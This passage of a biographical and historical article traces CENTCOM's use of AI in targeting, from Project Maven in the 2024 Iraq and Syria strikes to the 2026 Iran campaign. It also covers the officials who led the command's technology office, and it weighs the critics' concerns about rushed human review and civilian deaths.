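Fourteen months later, on February 2, 2024, the United States carried out more than 85 strikes on seven facilities in Iraq and Syria in response to the drone attack in Jordan. In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Moore said that algorithms developed under Maven had helped narrow down the targets. She said AI had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Bloomberg called her comments the strongest known confirmation that the American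 military was using computer vision to find targets that it then hit.

For about a year, CENTCOM had used its exercises to practice with algorithms that picked out objects in satellite pictures and other data. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Iranian-backed militias stepped up their attacks on American forces, the command began using the algorithms in operations, a change Moore described as "a pretty seamless shift".

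Moore said that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify them or launch weapons. In exercises in late 2023, CENTCOM also tried a recommendation engine that proposed the order of attack and the best weapon for each target, but it "frequently fell short" of humans. That result fits the difference between the tasks, since choosing how to attack a launcher takes far more information and judgment than spotting one in a picture.

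Moore responded to worries about mistakes by saying that a person checked the result at every step that involved AI, and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". Critics of such systems doubt that a human check always helps much, because a person who must review many suggestions quickly may start approving them by habit and become a "rubber stamp". Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, raised this concern about Maven in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). It cited an Israeli intelligence source who spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender had suggested in Gaza, and who felt they added nothing except a stamp of approval.

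The Israeli account of Lavender, a different system that marked people as suspected militants, shows that a military can have a human approve every target and still do very little checking. It does not show how CENTCOM's staff worked. Airwars also reported that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. At that rate, reviewers would have to reject most of the software's suggestions.

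At CSIS in September 2024, Moore said users "must, not should, must" check the outputs at every step. She worried that habit would lead people to think the software ran without them, and wanted the command to present AI as a first sorting of the material that left responsibility with the user. But her exercises also rewarded saving time, and a slide about CENTCOM's tools in CDAO's *Apps for Decision Advantage* (2024) carried the slogan "Speed wins!" Careful checking reduces the time the software saves. CENTCOM has not published how long its reviewers spent on a target or how often they rejected one.

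The strikes of February 2 also killed a civilian. Airwars and The Independent identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the American military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. His brother said the strike hit a parked car a few meters from him. Software could have identified the car correctly and he would still have died, because whoever approved the strike also had to know who was nearby.

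It is unknown whether AI helped select that target. A CENTCOM spokesperson first told the investigators that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process, but later said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. If the command kept no record of which targets came from the software, it could not reliably measure how well its human checks worked.

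## Departure, Navy service and the post after her, 2024 to 2026

Moore announced, probably in November 2024, that she was leaving CENTCOM to become an intelligence officer with US Naval Forces Europe-Africa and the Sixth Fleet, headquartered in Naples, Italy. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dated the announcement to November. Edwards (2024), in *CENTCOM CTO Schuyler Moore Stepping Down*, wrote that Moore had posted the news on LinkedIn "Friday". The article is dated December 10, which would put her post on December 6, but ExecutiveGov, which published it, filed it under November and may have changed the date later.

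The move came when the Navy Reserve, which she had joined in 2021, mobilized her, meaning it ordered her to serve full-time for a set period. Reservists usually serve part-time, about one weekend a month and two weeks a year, alongside a civilian job.

The Navy's European headquarters in Naples had been looking for reservists for about a year. In an article for the Navy Reserve, one reservist recalled a commander offering full-time posts there in October 2023, about a week after the destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi drones and missiles aimed at Israel. The reservist was surprised that the request came from Naples and not from the Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. Moore may therefore have kept working on some of the same conflicts, but her duties in Naples are not public.

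In her farewell post, Moore listed how many digital exercises, hackathons, innovation contests, training sessions for senior staff, and AI and counter-drone exercises her team had run. Edwards reported the categories but not the numbers.

When the command announced Moore's successor in February 2025, Kurilla called Moore "a national leader in defense innovation" and said she had "supercharged and mainstreamed innovation" in CENTCOM's fighting culture. He mentioned digital technology and the faster introduction of AI and counter-drone systems, and said she left a lasting legacy. His praise was a farewell from the general who had hired her, and he offered no measurements to support it.

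DefenseScoop's *Central Command gets new chief technology officer* (2025) reported that she was in Naples that same month. This is the latest clear account of her work, and what she did after the mobilization is unknown.

### Shanaberger and a larger job

Joy Shanaberger took over as chief technology officer in January 2025, and CENTCOM announced her hiring on February 28. She had more experience than Moore with Pentagon purchasing, which was useful because her new office could test equipment but had to persuade others to pay for it. During the Obama administration she was a special assistant in the office that then handled acquisition, technology and logistics. She later founded Boone, a company that supplied automation and other new technology to defense and intelligence agencies, and then advised Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary. According to CENTCOM, her work in Washington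 included joint programs for rapid production. She also has an MBA.

The command also had to replace its chief data officer, Michael Foster, who left in December 2024. Cyrus Jabbari succeeded him in May 2025, so Shanaberger spent her first months without a permanent counterpart for data. Jabbari had been the first chief data officer of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and in early 2024 he had also led an advisory group that oversaw how the department delivered new equipment. His job at the command was to bring data-driven tools into operations across the region (CENTCOM, 2025). Unlike Foster, a physicist, Jabbari had studied international relations and then nonproliferation and terrorism, along with Farsi.

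Admiral Brad Cooper succeeded Kurilla as commander in August 2025, according to SOFX's *US Navy Admiral Brad Cooper Assumes Command of CENTCOM* (2025). Cooper had led the Navy's forces in the region when they formed Task Force 59, so he already knew what an experimental unit could do. He had also worked in the same headquarters as Moore.

Within weeks he gave the chief technology officer a joint organization to lead, which Moore had not had. On September 23, CENTCOM (2025) announced the Rapid Employment Joint Task Force, with Shanaberger in charge. It would coordinate the components' work on equipment, software and "tech diplomacy", meaning work with other countries on new technology. Its staff would include specialists in acquisition, logistics and resources.

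Shanaberger aimed to put "combat-credible capability" into the hands of troops in 60 days or less. This goal may not be comparable with Moore's limit of about 12 months. Her office used that limit to decide which projects to accept, and CENTCOM did not specify when Shanaberger's 60 days began. A drone that the Army has already bought and tested can reach a base in 60 days, but a new design almost certainly cannot. Breaking Defense (2025) described the task force as a way to "pilfer tech from the services", which suggests that it would mostly move existing equipment faster.

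The command said the new organization would build on progress the components' task forces had made "in prior years". It did not mention Moore's office. It gave no budget, so the problem of who pays to keep a successful tool may have remained.

Shanaberger still held the post that September. When CENTCOM described the task force again in December, it mentioned "its chief technology officer" without giving a name, and it is unclear who holds the job at the end of 2026. Similar posts exist elsewhere. *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command* (Graham, 2026) reported that Ronzelle Green had succeeded Reid Novotny as that command's top AI official.

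### Attack drones and the war with Iran

The task force's first project was a squadron of one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode. CENTCOM announced the squadron, Task Force Scorpion Strike, on December 3, 2025, ten weeks after it launched Shanaberger's task force. The drones are called LUCAS, short for Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System. Crews can launch them by catapult, by rocket or from vehicles.

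The chief technology officer's share of this work is uncertain. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) says that special operations personnel led it and that it fitted one of the joint task force's areas of interest. Five months later, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) gave the joint task force much more credit, calling the squadron its first accomplished task. The earlier description is more specific about who did what, and it suggests that Shanaberger's people did more coordinating than building.

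The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, in a campaign the American military called Operation Epic Fury. Cooper told Congress that American forces used one-way attack drones of this class in combat for the first time during the campaign. He said the drones cost about a tenth as much per effect on a target as the weapons the military would normally use. He gave no launch or hit figures, so outsiders cannot check this comparison, which depends on how many drones get through.

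Cooper also said that the joint task force had quickly developed and fielded defenses against enemy drones at key locations, "successfully neutralizing the threat". However, at least seven American troops died in the first ten days of the war, some of them in an Iranian drone attack in Kuwait. The defenses may have arrived after that attack, and Cooper did not say which locations they protected.

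Task Force 59, Moore's old unit, also moved into combat. On June 8, one of its Corsair drone boats helped rescue the two crew members of an Army helicopter that went down off Oman. A month later, CENTCOM sent three Corsairs against the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, where they damaged a submarine and ship maintenance facilities. That attack was the first reported American use of one-way attack boats in combat, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute analysis *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*.

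In Moore's time the unit mostly used its boats to watch the sea, whereas the boats sent to Bandar Abbas were meant to be lost. Saronic, the Corsair's maker, unveiled it in October 2024, more than two years after Moore left Bahrain.

CENTCOM also extended its drone and AI work to partner countries. In August, CENTCOM (2026) announced Task Force Falcon Strike, a multinational unit for attack drones that operate above, on and below the sea. A few weeks earlier, CENTCOM (2026) had announced Talon Synapse, an AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. About 20 Americans and Emiratis would work in Abu Dhabi on AI for intelligence, protecting infrastructure and monitoring the region. AGSI reported that Talon Synapse launched in late August.

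*U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes a former senior defense official who called the plan "a good idea in principle" but considered it unusually broad. The official wanted to know what classified information the two sides could share, who would approve the sharing, and how they would protect the networks from Iranian attack. A task force limited to unclassified data will have little to offer the people who choose targets or defend bases, but using classified data requires each country to trust the other's security.

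### AI in the targeting of Iran

CENTCOM used AI on a far larger scale in this war than in the 85 or so strikes of February 2024. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cooper later counted more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days of major combat.

In a video released on March 11, Cooper said that AI tools helped his staff sift through huge amounts of data and could reduce some work from hours or days to seconds. He did not name the tools. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* cited reports that they included Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the terms for using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

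In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan described how the systems worked together. Maven combined intelligence from many sources, identified possible targets and ranked them by priority. Claude worked inside Maven as an extra layer of reasoning. Anduril's Lattice, the display that CENTCOM had tested at Desert Guardian, combined sensor data.

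If this is right, the software was doing more than it had under Moore, when a tool for sequencing attacks often did worse than people. It is not publicly known whether CENTCOM compared the newer software with human planners before relying on it in Iran. Moore had left more than a year before the war and the tools had changed, so crediting or blaming her office for their performance would be guesswork.

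Some of the AI was used for purposes other than choosing targets. Brennan also cited the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time it took to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is one of the clearer benefits, since a crew needs a warning about a missile battery before reaching it.

Cooper said, as Moore had in 2022, that humans would always make the final decision on targets. The pace makes it hard to know what that meant in practice. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each, because many teams could work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time for reviewing targets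 was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. American officials quoted in several news reports confirmed US involvement, and the reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation, so AI's role remains unsettled. People working from outdated intelligence could have made the same mistake without any software. But software that draws on an old record can carry the error into a list of recommendations, where it looks as well supported as the other entries.

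Feldstein's broader criticism was that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. The course of the war gives him some support. Cooper told Congress in May that Iran could no longer project power across the region, but in November it was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor cited an Axios report that Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. This is a failing of strategy more than of software, but it exposes a limit of judging tools by the time they save, as Moore's exercises had. A targeting tool can save time whether or not the strikes achieve anything.

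Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, was more concerned with what happens after a strike. In his experience, civilians often died because nobody challenged a false assumption, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. He thought checking the result mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. CENTCOM had no answer about AI's part in the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

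Lewis said that militaries seldom get AI features for preventing civilian harm because they seldom ask for them. Moore had wanted the command to choose tools based on what users asked for. Under that approach, a targeting team would have to request a feature that warned them when a building had become a school, even though it might slow their work.
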